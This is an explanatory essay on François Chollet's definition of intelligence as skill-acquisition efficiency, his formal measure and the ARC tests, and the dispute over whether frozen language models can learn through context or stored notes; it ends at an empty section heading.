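# Intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, and whether frozen AI models can have it

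## What a frozen model is and what the dispute is about

A frozen model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, do not change while people use it. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are frozen. A company trains the model, releases it, and runs the same weights for everyone until the next version comes out. People disagree about whether such a model can be generally intelligent. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and many people conclude that a model whose weights no longer change cannot have it. Others reply that a frozen model does learn while it is in use, or that Chollet's definition is the wrong way to judge it.

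### Training and freezing

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. The strength of each connection is called a weight (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The network takes in text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. If θ is all the weights and c is the text so far, the model computes P(next token | c, θ). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of c and runs the model again, building up an answer one token at a time.

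Training sets θ. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples. At each point in a text, the model assigns some probability to the token that actually comes next, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. According to the same report, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the weights further with more selective material, such as worked examples of a task, or rewards for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check.

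After that the changes stop, and every later use of the model runs the formula with the same θ. In *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke contrasts this with a new employee, who learns the company's systems and may become an expert in them. Models, he writes, are "always exactly as capable as the first moment you use them."

Neural networks do not have to be frozen, and providers do revise their models. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes that they do this centrally, every few weeks or months, and not after each conversation. Each revised model is then frozen too. One reason for the practice is that further training on new material can damage abilities the network already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Freezing also keeps a model's approvals valid. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points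 out that a released model gathers benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes an external sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, the approvals no longer apply to the model in use. Some experimental systems do adjust their weights on the material in front of them, including examples from the task they are being tested on (test-time training). Those systems are not frozen, so the argument below does not apply to them.

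### What still changes during use

Although θ is fixed, the context c varies a great deal. It is everything the model can read while producing its next output: the user's request, standing instructions, documents, any tool results, and the text the model has produced so far.

Suppose someone connects a frozen model to an unfamiliar video game that comes without instructions. After every move, software adds a description of the screen to the context. The model's first moves are close to random. By the fortieth move, the context contains a record of a door opening all three times the model stepped on a red tile, and of the level ending when it touched a blue one. The model now heads for red tiles, avoids blue ones, and completes the level. Its weights stay the same throughout, and only the record in the context grows.

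This is in-context learning, which means improvement at a task caused by what is in the context, with no change to the weights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, uses the example of a thermostat to show that responding differently to different inputs is not enough to count as learning. The game is a better candidate because the play improves in response to evidence from earlier moves, but part of the dispute is whether this fully counts as learning.

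The next day the same person opens a new session. The weights are unchanged, the context again holds only the standing instructions, and the model walks into the blue tile. According to *Learning by Doing* (2026), each run of an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) starts from the same weights and the same prompt, so a success in one run does not change the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote much the same in a passage that VentureBeat quoted, saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

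Keeping one session open forever would not solve this, because a context has a maximum length and quality declines before that limit. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that models recall details less accurately as the context fills up. This is partly because the network relates every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises a nearly full context and continues from the summary. The summary always loses some detail. For example, a summary of the game might keep the rule about red tiles but omit the one level where the rule failed.

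Saving notes outside the context is a sturdier remedy. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a page of technical documentation, describes a folder that persists between sessions, where Claude can create, read, edit and delete files. Claude has a standing instruction to check the folder first and to assume that its context could vanish at any moment. With such a folder, the model could start the second session of the game with a note about the red and blue tiles instead of having to rediscover them.

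Anthropic describes a similar real case, in which Claude played Pokémon over thousands of steps with the help of its own notes. These included running tallies, maps of explored places and records of which attacks worked on which opponents. After each context reset, Claude read the notes and continued the game. The parallel is imperfect because people have written an enormous amount about Pokémon, so some of what looks like learning from notes may have come from training. An unfamiliar game would be a cleaner test.

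Notes need software to store them and return them to the model. That software is part of the harness, which is everything around a model that determines what it sees, what it can do and what is kept from one step to the next. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the harness's contents into memory, skills (tools and procedures the model can call on) and protocols, such as the standing instructions. All of these can change while the model's weights stay fixed. In one experiment in *Learning by Doing*, a strong model worked through a set of tasks, a system called Zep turned the records of its successes into written procedures, and weaker models then attempted the same tasks with and without those procedures. Every weaker model passed more tasks with them. The gain came mostly on tasks the strong model had already solved, and the main tests did not measure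 transfer to new tasks. The result is therefore good evidence that a harness can preserve a solution for later use, but little evidence about whether it can do the same for a general ability.

### Continual learning

Without notes, the model in the second session lacks continual learning, which is learning that happens during use and is kept from one task to the next. Keeping what was learned is called retention, and it counts only if what was kept helps later.

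Researchers have not always defined continual learning so broadly. In the classical version, as Hou and colleagues describe it, a network trains on a sequence of tasks with little or no access to data from earlier ones, and the aim is to do well on the latest task without getting worse at the others. This version assumes that whatever the system learns is stored in its weights, so it rules out continual learning in a frozen model. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) drops that assumption and defines continual learning as growing competence in a changing world. Between tasks, the learner may change its weights, edit its prompt, write to an external memory or do nothing. It is judged by how well it then performs, both on tasks it has already met and on those still to come.

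*Continual Learning*, an essay subtitled "The Missing Piece of AGI" (AGI being artificial general intelligence), argues that keeping a folder of notes does not count as learning. Notes store experience, whereas learning from it would mean refining the system's internal representations and generalizing across tasks. A note about red tiles helps with this game and perhaps with no other, while a person who has played ten strange games is usually quicker at the eleventh. Hou and colleagues take a middle position, which depends on who does the updating. If a developer reads the logs and adds the rule about blue tiles to the prompt, the system has improved but the developer did the learning. If the model writes the rule down itself and uses it the next day, the system has updated itself without the developer. They accept that a few systems of this kind genuinely learn continually, though the methods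 are immature.

### The argument and the replies to it

The case against frozen models comes in many versions. Stripped down, it runs:

1. General intelligence is the efficient acquisition of new skills.
2. A frozen model acquires no new skills.
3. So a frozen model is not generally intelligent.

Step 1 summarises Chollet's definition. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC tests built on that definition, describes AGI on its *ARC-AGI Series* page as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans." On this view, skill alone proves little about intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to whatever level of skill a test demands. Greg Kamradt, the organisation's president, gave the standard example in an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* when he said that programs that win at chess and Go "can't go and learn English."

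Step 2 relies on the facts about freezing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Benchmarks and Solutions in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of AI agents that write software, states without qualification that once deployed, agents are "frozen in time" and cannot learn from their own mistakes. The second session of the game is an example of this limitation.

The conclusion follows only if "acquire" means the same in both steps. If acquiring a skill means becoming able to do something one could not do before, the first session of the game looks like a counterexample to step 2. If it means still having the skill the next day, step 2 is true of the model on its own, but step 1 then makes retention part of intelligence, which is a stronger claim and needs its own defence. "Frozen model" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean the weights alone, which keep nothing from the first session, or the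 weights together with a harness and a folder of notes, which may keep a good deal.

Some people worry about frozen models without relying on any definition of intelligence. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has agreed. They see it as an obstacle between present systems and general intelligence, and they could be right even if the three-step argument is bad.

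If the argument is sound, high scores on tests of skill are not in themselves progress towards general intelligence, no matter how many tests a model passes. A generally intelligent system would also have to change its weights while in use, unless learning in context or with the help of notes turns out to be enough.

One way to resist the conclusion is to deny step 1 and judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it acquired its abilities. For example, one popular definition of AGI, which ARC Prize quotes and rejects, is a system that can automate most economically valuable work. But denying step 1 helps frozen models less than one might expect, because some lists of the abilities an AGI should have include learning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) asks whether an AI can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and its list of abilities includes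 continually learning new information. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also lists learning. The argument would still work with a weaker first step, that general intelligence merely requires learning new skills, so a defender of frozen models has to reject that too or dispute step 2.

Someone who denies step 2 holds either that the model really did acquire a skill in the first session, or that the model and its notes together acquire skills even if the weights do not. Hou and colleagues describe one school of thought that treats continual learning as a systems engineering problem. On this view, a combination of models, memory and retrieval with enough context and computing power will behave indistinguishably from something that learns continually. The critic can naturally answer that the imitation fails on long or unfamiliar work, which experiments can test.

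The remaining reply objects that the critics chose step 1 because it secures their conclusion. If only a lasting change inside the system counts as acquiring a skill, frozen models fail by definition, and there is no need to test one. This objection could be correct even if frozen models do lack general intelligence, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But step 1 as stated mentions neither weights nor retention, so an objector would have to show that Chollet's definition already includes one of them or that the critics have added it.

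## Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

Step 1 of the argument against frozen models is a short version of the definition in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The full definition says that a system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors (how much of a task's solution it contained before it started), its experience (how much relevant and new information it received while learning) and the generalization difficulty (how far the solution it needed at the test differed from what had sufficed in training). Chollet offers this as a useful target for AI research, not as the only valid definition. Neither version mentions weights or retention.

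### Buying skill

For decades AI researchers measured progress by skill at particular tasks, such as chess, Go or sorting photographs. Chollet objects that developers can raise a system's skill at any fixed task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data, without making the system more intelligent.

Chess shows that a machine can master a task through built-in knowledge. The psychologist Allen Newell observed in 1973 that chess involves planning, search and several kinds of learning, and researchers assumed that a machine would need those general abilities to master the game. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world, without most of those abilities. It was a fixed program that searched through possible moves, and neither the program nor the know-how behind it carried over to anything except similar board games.

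Chollet uses a lookup table, or hashtable, to show how more data can increase skill without improving generalization. The table stores pairs of inputs and outputs, and an input that is missing from it gets the output of the nearest stored input. If the inputs are situations from a video game and the outputs are good moves, a table with a few hundred entries plays badly, but one with a dense enough sample of everything that can happen in the game plays superbly. Some stored situation is then always close to the current one. The fuller table generalizes no better, because it still only copies the nearest entry. His later textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, adds that developers have to retrain or rebuild such a system after a small rule change that a human player would adapt to at once.

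Chollet thought that the neural networks of 2019 closely resembled this table. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. This is good evidence that one system was brittle, but it doesn't establish what all neural networks can do. Chollet allowed that later methods might generalize better, but argued that a high score would not show that they did.

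A lookup table and a quick learner can reach the same score, so one cannot tell from the score which of them produced it. A highly skilled system may still be intelligent, but to judge whether it is, one has to look at how it acquired the skill.

### The process and its output

Suppose an engineer works out the answer to an IQ test question and writes a program that outputs it. Chollet says the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof. The intelligence was in the engineer's thinking, which produced the program and could have dealt with a vast range of other questions. In a talk reported in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compared skill to driving on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads.

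People confuse skill with intelligence because the two go together in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that could also have learned many other things. A machine may have gained its skill differently. Chollet uses this difference to answer the old complaint that whenever a computer does something clever, critics decide it was not really thinking. He thinks the critics have a point, because the intelligence belonged to the researchers who built the program. He concludes that being good at a task never demonstrates intelligence, except when the task is to learn new skills of many different kinds.

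"Process" may not be quite the right word. In *On a measure of intelligence*, a critique written as a dialogue, Gurevich (2024) has one speaker object that intelligence is usually thought of as a capacity, and suggest that the process is really skill acquisition. That reading fits the mathematics better, because the formula measures how efficiently a learner can turn information into skill, which is a capacity seen in the process of acquiring skill.

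The engineer's program also shows why a test must be new to a system's developers as well as to the system. The program's author had already seen the question, even though the program had never been given it. Chollet therefore asks for developer-aware generalization, meaning success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. He also grades generalization by how far it extends. A classifier that recognises new photographs of cats after seeing thousands of others generalizes locally. A robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee generalizes broadly. People show extreme generalization, because they can take on tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have encountered before.

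### Human tasks as the scope

Efficiency must be measured over a range of tasks. Chollet starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that any two optimization methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. One learner can therefore beat another only on some selection of problems. Chollet acknowledges that the theorem alone does not show that human intelligence is narrow, because the problems in our universe are not an even sample of all possible ones.

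Chollet uses examples to argue that human intelligence is narrow. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, which resembles everyday navigation. When asked to find the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, have more trouble in three, and fail in four. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person tends to do well at running, swimming and climbing, so fitness is general in a sense, but it would not help that person on the surface of Venus.

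Chollet concludes that every measure of intelligence needs a stated scope, and he chooses the tasks that make up human life because they are the only ones people can currently assess. He therefore disagrees with the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed a single absolute scale for all possible agents.

Chollet's 2019 definition also makes general intelligence a matter of degree. He writes that it "is not a binary property which a system either possesses or lacks." The argument that frozen models cannot have general intelligence therefore needs a threshold, which the 2019 definition does not contain. ARC Prize's definition of AGI uses human learning efficiency as the threshold.

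### Core Knowledge as the baseline

Using humans as the standard of comparison means considering what they are born with. Chollet divides this into reflexes, such as an infant's grasp, strategies for learning, and knowledge of the world. Reflexes are too specific to matter for a test of general intelligence. Learning strategies are what the test is meant to measure, so he does not correct for them. That leaves knowledge to correct for, because a test-taker who starts with more of it can look quicker without being better at learning. He admits that the boundary between knowledge and learning strategies is blurred. For example, the brain's machinery for navigating a flat surface could count as knowledge about space or as part of how people learn.

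For a list of this knowledge he turned to Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology associated with Elizabeth Spelke. It holds that human thinking grows from a few systems that people share from the start of life:

- **Objects:** things hold together, go on existing when out of sight, and affect one another only by contact.
- **Agents:** some things have goals and pursue them efficiently.
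- **Number:** small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- **Space:** things have distances and directions, and can be inside or outside one another.

According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a study of programs for solving ARC puzzles, Spelke and her co-author Katherine Kinzler also considered a fifth system, for social understanding. Chollet included only four and conceded that psychologists had not settled the exact list.

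Chollet described this knowledge as innate in 2019, but Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say in *ARC Prize 2025* that children acquire it very early, typically before the age of four. The list has also changed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the report on the newest version of the test, lists basic physics, such as gravity and bouncing, separately and no longer includes number. The baseline is best seen as a reasonable working assumption about what every human test-taker knows.

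Test tasks should therefore require only this knowledge. That excludes written English because, as ARC Prize explains, it would handicap people who do not know the language and any AI that had not read a great deal of text. Chollet adds that nobody should use such a test on a system with more extensive priors than the test assumes. People disagree about whether pretraining gives a language model such priors.

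### Learners, skill programs and the blank start

The unfamiliar video game with the red and blue tiles can illustrate the three parts of the formal definition. The task is the game, which presents situations (screens), receives responses (moves), scores them and gives feedback. The intelligent system is the learner, which has an internal state, a procedure for updating that state, and a procedure for writing programs that play the game. The third part is the skill program, which is any program the learner writes this way. It takes in a screen and returns a move.

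Chollet describes a skill program as "a frozen version of the system's task-specific capabilities." In one of his examples, the intelligent system is a training algorithm for game-playing neural networks, together with the code that sets up the network. The skill program is the finished network that this system outputs for one game. It is debatable whether a large language model given a new task is acting as the intelligent system or as a skill program.

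Learning takes place in a training phase, which repeats the following steps:

1. The task presents a situation.
2. The learner writes a skill program from its current state, without having seen the situation.
3. The skill program responds.
4. The task scores the response and returns feedback, which may be complete, partial, delayed or empty.
5. The learner uses the situation, the response and the feedback to update its state, and the task moves on to its own next state.

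When training ends, the learner produces a final skill program. In the evaluation phase, this program responds to a new series of situations without further involvement from the learner, though it may have a working memory. The program's skill is its average score over all possible evaluations, so this formalism treats skill as a property of the program and intelligence as a property of the learner.

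Chollet's evaluation phase excludes the learner because it only measures what the learner has achieved by a given moment. In a real exam, a child can still work things out. Chollet notes that such an exam, in which the whole system goes on adapting, would count in his formalism as more training with blank feedback.

For simplicity, he also assumes that the learner's state does not carry over between tasks, so the learner starts each one with only its built-in priors. A learner that masters the tile game and then forgets it completely before the next game therefore scores no lower under the formula. It does have to retain what it learns within a task, or its final program would be no better than its first. He notes that one could extend the set-up to lifelong learning, which would bring it closer to how animals and people learn. The formalism treats the learner's state as a string of bits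 and does not specify where a system must store it.

### Measuring information by the length of programs

To compare the knowledge a learner started with and the knowledge it picked up, Chollet uses a common unit from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length is the string's algorithmic complexity, written H. A string of a million sevens has a low H because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a high H because no program much shorter than the record itself can print it.

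Relative complexity, H(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes y as something the program gets "for free". If x is this year's telephone directory and y is last year's, H(x | y) is small because the program only needs to contain the changes. Programs are strings of bits too, so the same measure can express how much of one program is already in another.

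Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches a chosen level of skill at the task, and let L₀ be the learner before training begins. Priors are then

P = [H(S) − H(S | L₀)] / H(S)

This is the fraction of the solution that the learner already contains. P is 0 if the learner is no help in writing S, and close to 1 if the learner already contains S. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a learner that knows a lot about botany has barely higher priors for the tile game than one that doesn't.

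L₀ covers the whole initial system, including its procedures for learning, so the formula does not make the exception for learning strategies that Chollet makes in his prose. In practice, the formula and the prose agree only when a general strategy contains little of the solution to any particular task.

Experience adds up, over the steps of training, the information that each step made available. If the learner is in state Lₜ and receives data dₜ, then

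E = Σ [H(S | Lₜ) − H(S | Lₜ, dₜ)] / H(S)

Each term is the amount by which a perfect learner, starting from that state, could have reduced its uncertainty about the solution. Noise and irrelevant data add nothing, and neither does repeating what the learner has already learned. Information the learner missed counts again when it is repeated, so E can rise above 1. In Chollet's example of 100 training steps, a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten, so only those ten count as its experience, while all 100 count for a slower learner that needs them all.

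For generalization difficulty, let R be the shortest program that responds perfectly to everything in training. Then

GD = H(S | R, L₀) / H(S)

Generalization difficulty (GD) is the fraction of the solution left to write, given the initial learner and the simplest program that fits the training. The paper describes it as the fraction these explain, but the formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained, and the discussion follows the formula. If the simplest program that fits the training also passes the test, GD is zero and the task requires no generalization.

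A small example from the paper shows why the shortest program that fits the training data often fails on new cases. The training data are two points on a line, −0.75 labeled False and 0.15 labeled True. Roughly the shortest program that fits them labels a number True only if it is positive. The test point is −0.1, whose correct label is True, so this program gets it wrong. A program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15. This second program is longer because it keeps information that was not needed to fit the training data, and a program needs such information to be ready for unexpected cases.

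### The formula and three learners

For a single task and a single course of training, the learner's score is schematically

value × skill × GD / (P + E)

The bottom of the fraction is all the information about the task that the learner had, whether from the start or from training. The top rewards skill that reaches beyond what training required. The full formula averages over tasks and over the ways training might go:

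Intelligence = average over tasks in the scope of [ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E)]

Here ω is the value the evaluator places on solving the task, and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it (not a network's weights, which are also often written as θ). C is a curriculum, one possible sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the learner up to the required skill, so a learner that reaches it half the time scores about half as much as one that always does. Chollet also gives a version that replaces θ with the highest skill the learner can reach.

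Three hypothetical learners all become equally good at the same task. Value and skill both equal 1, and each learner has one curriculum, which is certain to occur.

| Learner | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Learner A starts with a fifth of the solution and gets the rest from training. Learner B starts with nine tenths, much like a nearly full lookup table. Both would score the same on a test of skill, but A scores eight times as high on Chollet's measure of intelligence.

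B's generalization difficulty is lower than A's on the same task because this measure takes the initial learner into account, and B starts with most of the information needed to get from the training to the test, which A lacks. The information to close A's gap of 0.4 can still come from the training data. That data can contain details that the simplest program fitting it discards but a good learner keeps, such as the exact positions of the two points on the line.

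Learner C starts where A does and faces the same difficulty, but has to be told things repeatedly. The repetitions raise its experience to 1.8 and halve its score.

### How preparation limits the score

B's low score follows from the definitions themselves. Extra information never makes a string harder to produce, apart from a small fixed cost, because a program can simply ignore it. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) states this as H(x | y) ≤ H(x) + c, where c is a constant that does not depend on x or y. The same reasoning holds when the initial learner is already available as input, so

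H(S | R, L₀) ≤ H(S | L₀) + c

Dividing both sides by H(S) turns the left side into GD. By the definition of priors, H(S | L₀) / H(S) equals 1 − P. Therefore

GD ≤ 1 − P + c / H(S)

Unless the solution is very short, the last term is tiny, and generalization difficulty cannot exceed 1 − P. With value and skill at 1, the score on a task is at most (1 − P) / (P + E). Given its priors and experience, learner B could not have scored more than 0.1 however hard the test was, and learner A scored four times that. With no experience, the maximum score is (1 − P) / P, which is 1 when P is 0.5, about 0.11 when P is 0.9, and about 0.01 when P is 0.99. A system that contains the whole solution at the start scores about zero, no matter how well it performs. Chollet makes the same point when he says that a system able to pass the evaluation from the start would do poorly on his measure.

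This result concerns preparation for one task, and P can be high for one task and low for another. A chess master measured from the end of years of study would score about zero at chess but might score well at learning Japanese. By this bound, a system is unintelligent over a whole scope only if its preparation covers most of that scope.

### Limits of the formula

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, so the values for the three learners above are stipulated. Finding the shortest program that produces a string requires knowing what every shorter program does, but some of them run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Gurevich points out that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of H. Compression gives upper limits on H, but no guarantee of how close they are.

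Gurevich also raises an objection about the constant c. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes that length by at most a constant, which theorists usually ignore, but GD is a ratio, and adding a constant to both lengths can change it greatly. If the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 100, GD is 0.01. In a language that adds a million to every length, they become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and GD is almost exactly 1. Such a language is contrived, and Gurevich grants that one could in principle choose a language with little built into it. The objection is still serious for tasks with short solutions, which may well include ARC puzzles. Gurevich concludes that the mathematics is an inspiration for the approach and not its foundation, which seems right.

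To hold the unmeasurable quantities steady, Chollet recommends comparing systems that share a scope, have similar priors and can reach the same level of skill, and then asking which needs the least experience. ARC gives every test-taker a few worked examples of each puzzle, about three on average in the original version, and counts the puzzles solved. One weakness of ARC that Chollet lists is that he had no measure of how much generalization each puzzle requires, which he hoped to estimate from how well people do. An ARC score measures skill at puzzles the test-taker has not seen before, and is evidence of efficiency only to the extent that the test-takers started with similar knowledge.

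The evaluator chooses the values. Suppose one system scores 0.4 at learning spatial puzzles and 0.1 at learning languages, and another has the reverse scores. Which system is more intelligent depends on the values the evaluator gives to puzzles and languages, so two evaluators could disagree without disputing any facts about either system. Chollet accepts this, and calls the value of one scope over another entirely subjective.

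The required level of skill is a choice too. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) criticises definitions based on learning efficiency partly because how fast a learner gains skill varies so much along the learning curve. One learner may reach a decent standard quickly and then stall, while another starts slowly and overtakes it. Fixing a common threshold, as Chollet advises, makes the comparison definite, but a different threshold could reverse the result.

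Finally, the formula accounts for information but not computing power. A learner that tests a billion candidate programs after each example can score the same as one that finds the answer immediately. *On the universal definition of intelligence* criticizes such definitions more generally for assuming unlimited resources and computing time. Chollet listed computing, time, energy and risk as further kinds of efficiency that others might add, but judged that information efficiency was the most useful one to pursue in 2019.

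Chollet has since given computing more weight. *Deep Learning with Python* treats minimizing resource use as the entire point of intelligence, and dismisses trying every possible program as a shortcut to solving ARC that needs no intelligence. The 2019 formula would not count the computing used in such a search. *ARC-AGI-3* combines data, time, computing and risk into a single measure, action efficiency, which compares the number of moves a system needs in an unfamiliar game with the number people need when playing it for the first time. But only moves in the game count, so a system that computes for an hour before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves immediately.

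## The case that frozen models lack general intelligence

Anyone who holds that a frozen model acquires no new skills has to explain how it answers questions nobody has asked before. Chollet proposed that the model finds and runs a small program already stored in its weights. If so, the model learned the seemingly new skill during training.

### Fetching and applying stored programs

The idea grew out of word2vec, a system that Google researchers built in 2013. It turned each word into a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in space, and placed words that often occur together close to one another. The researchers then found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen", although nobody had trained the system to do this.

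In October 2023 Chollet, in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, proposed that language models contain millions of complicated operations, which he called vector programs. In his account, when a user asks a model to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" locate one program, and the poem and Shakespeare's name are its inputs. The programs lie in a continuous space, so a model can also blend neighbouring ones to produce things that were never in its training data. He described this as one mental model among others.

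He thought that dealing with novelty requires a stock of building blocks and the ability to combine them into a new program, and that language models had plenty of building blocks but lacked that ability. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he wrote that this "memorize, fetch, apply" approach can reach any level of skill with the right training data but "cannot adapt to novelty or pick up new skills on the fly."

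Chollet gave some of his evidence in a June 2024 interview with Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Chollet said that models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed at nine. A person who knows the method finds nine no harder than three, so the models had apparently memorized special cases. That is a fair inference about those models, but it doesn't show that fixed weights caused the failure, because a network with fixed weights could also store the general method.

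Patel offered Google's Gemini 1.5 as a counterexample. Given a dictionary and a grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, it learned to translate into that language, which was not in its training data. Chollet assumed that the model had reused a suitable template from its training. But nobody can list the templates a model holds, so a defender of his account can attribute every success to retrieval and every failure to novelty. Chollet did say that he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts to tasks that are truly new relative to its training data. That makes his account testable, and he regarded ARC as the test.

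His account also had an exception from early on. In a post quoted in *francois chollet on the limitations of llms in reasoning*, he wrote that models cannot go beyond what they know until someone adds active inference (adapting the model to the task at hand) or runs them in a search loop. By December 2024 he had concluded that OpenAI's o3, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, could adapt to new tasks. He guessed it did so by searching possible lines of reasoning, which needs no change to the weights. Since he does not think fetch-and-apply covers every frozen model, it is best read as an account of models that answer immediately.

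### AlphaStar and slow learning

Another version of the case starts from how much practice AI systems need. The essay *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025 as "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, and that no collection of slowly learned skills, however large, amounts to it.

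The main example is AlphaStar, which the AI company DeepMind developed to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which opponents build and command armies in real time. AlphaStar first imitated recordings of human games, then played against itself for 60,000 years of game time to reach the Grandmaster league, the top 200 players in each region. The essayist deliberately overestimates human practice by assuming a professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which adds up to about 23 years. Dividing 60,000 by 23 shows that the human learned more than 2,500 times as fast. The true ratio is larger, because real professionals are mostly younger and sleep more, and the calculation ignores the human games that AlphaStar studied first.

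The comparison counts only experience of the game, but people come to StarCraft already knowing what a map, an army and a surprise attack are. Correcting for those priors, as Chollet's definition does, would narrow the gap, but it seems very unlikely to account for a factor of 2,600.

A more serious limitation is that AlphaStar's weights were changing during the 60,000 years, which were all training. The figure shows how slowly one network learned by changing its weights, but the dispute about frozen models is over how quickly a finished language model learns from its context. The essayist explained in the comments that the argument does not depend on freezing. On this view, even a model that learned continually from new data would learn far too slowly to do most human jobs. If so, unfreezing models would not be enough, and the main fault is in the learning method rather than the freezing.

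The essay's title comes from a separate point about what it means to have a skill. A professional such as MaNa, whom AlphaStar beat, may lose his first few games against a bizarre new strategy, but he will then adjust. The essayist thinks we assume this ability when we say he can play StarCraft. AlphaStar could not adjust, and some top players suspected that its win rate levelled off because the same few Grandmasters kept meeting it and learned its weaknesses. If they were right, AlphaStar would probably beat a human in a best-of-five match but lose a best-of-100 match spread over a month. The essayist admits that this is anecdotal, but it resembles what happened to OpenAI Five when the public played it.

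This goes a little too far as a claim about the word "skill". A retired StarCraft player who no longer keeps up with new strategies can still play, but will lose more often as the years pass. It is more accurate to say that a skill that cannot adjust loses its value in jobs and contests that keep changing. How much a frozen model can adjust is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a single long session and a month of separate ones.

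Much of the rest of the essay is about whether more training could close the gap. It cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning (training by reward) for language models by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. It also notes that some skills, such as psychotherapy, have few recordings to learn from. From these arguments, the essayist estimated the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. One commenter objected that better algorithms have driven much of the recent progress, so limited electricity would not necessarily limit ability. These arguments bear more on forecasts than on whether freezing rules out intelligence.

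### Adaptation as the definition

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Knowledge is insufficient when the system has no procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and resources are insufficient when it lacks the time such a procedure would take. The system must also handle new tasks with any content, whenever they arrive. Adapting means using past experience to predict the future, and it must happen within a single system's lifetime, which excludes evolution.

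Wang describes the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability". He calls this instinct in animals and computation in computers. A frozen model looks like a clear case, since the same weights and context always give the same next-token probabilities.

But Wang allows an intelligent system to have fixed parts. He accepts that every computer runs on algorithms, and his own system, NARS, applies a fixed set of inference rules to beliefs that change with experience. One could describe a frozen model similarly, with the weights as the rules and the context and notes as the beliefs. The model in the tile game would then be an adaptive system, but only until the session ends and everything it has learned disappears. Wang's definition is a strong argument against calling the weights alone intelligent, but a much weaker one against a model that keeps its own notes.

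Wang also says that adaptation refers to the attempt, not the result. A system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience is adapting even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. In a stable environment, a system with fixed abilities may well do better than one that adapts. On this view, no test score could show that a system with fixed abilities is intelligent. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success a slightly larger role, because success matters when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. That seems right, because a definition that ignores results departs somewhat from ordinary usage, and Wang himself lists closeness to ordinary usage among the marks of a good definition.

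Wang presents his definition as a working one that sets a goal for research, and he does not call the rival definitions false. So a critic of frozen models who adopts it still needs to explain why adaptation is the right goal.

### A world too big to store

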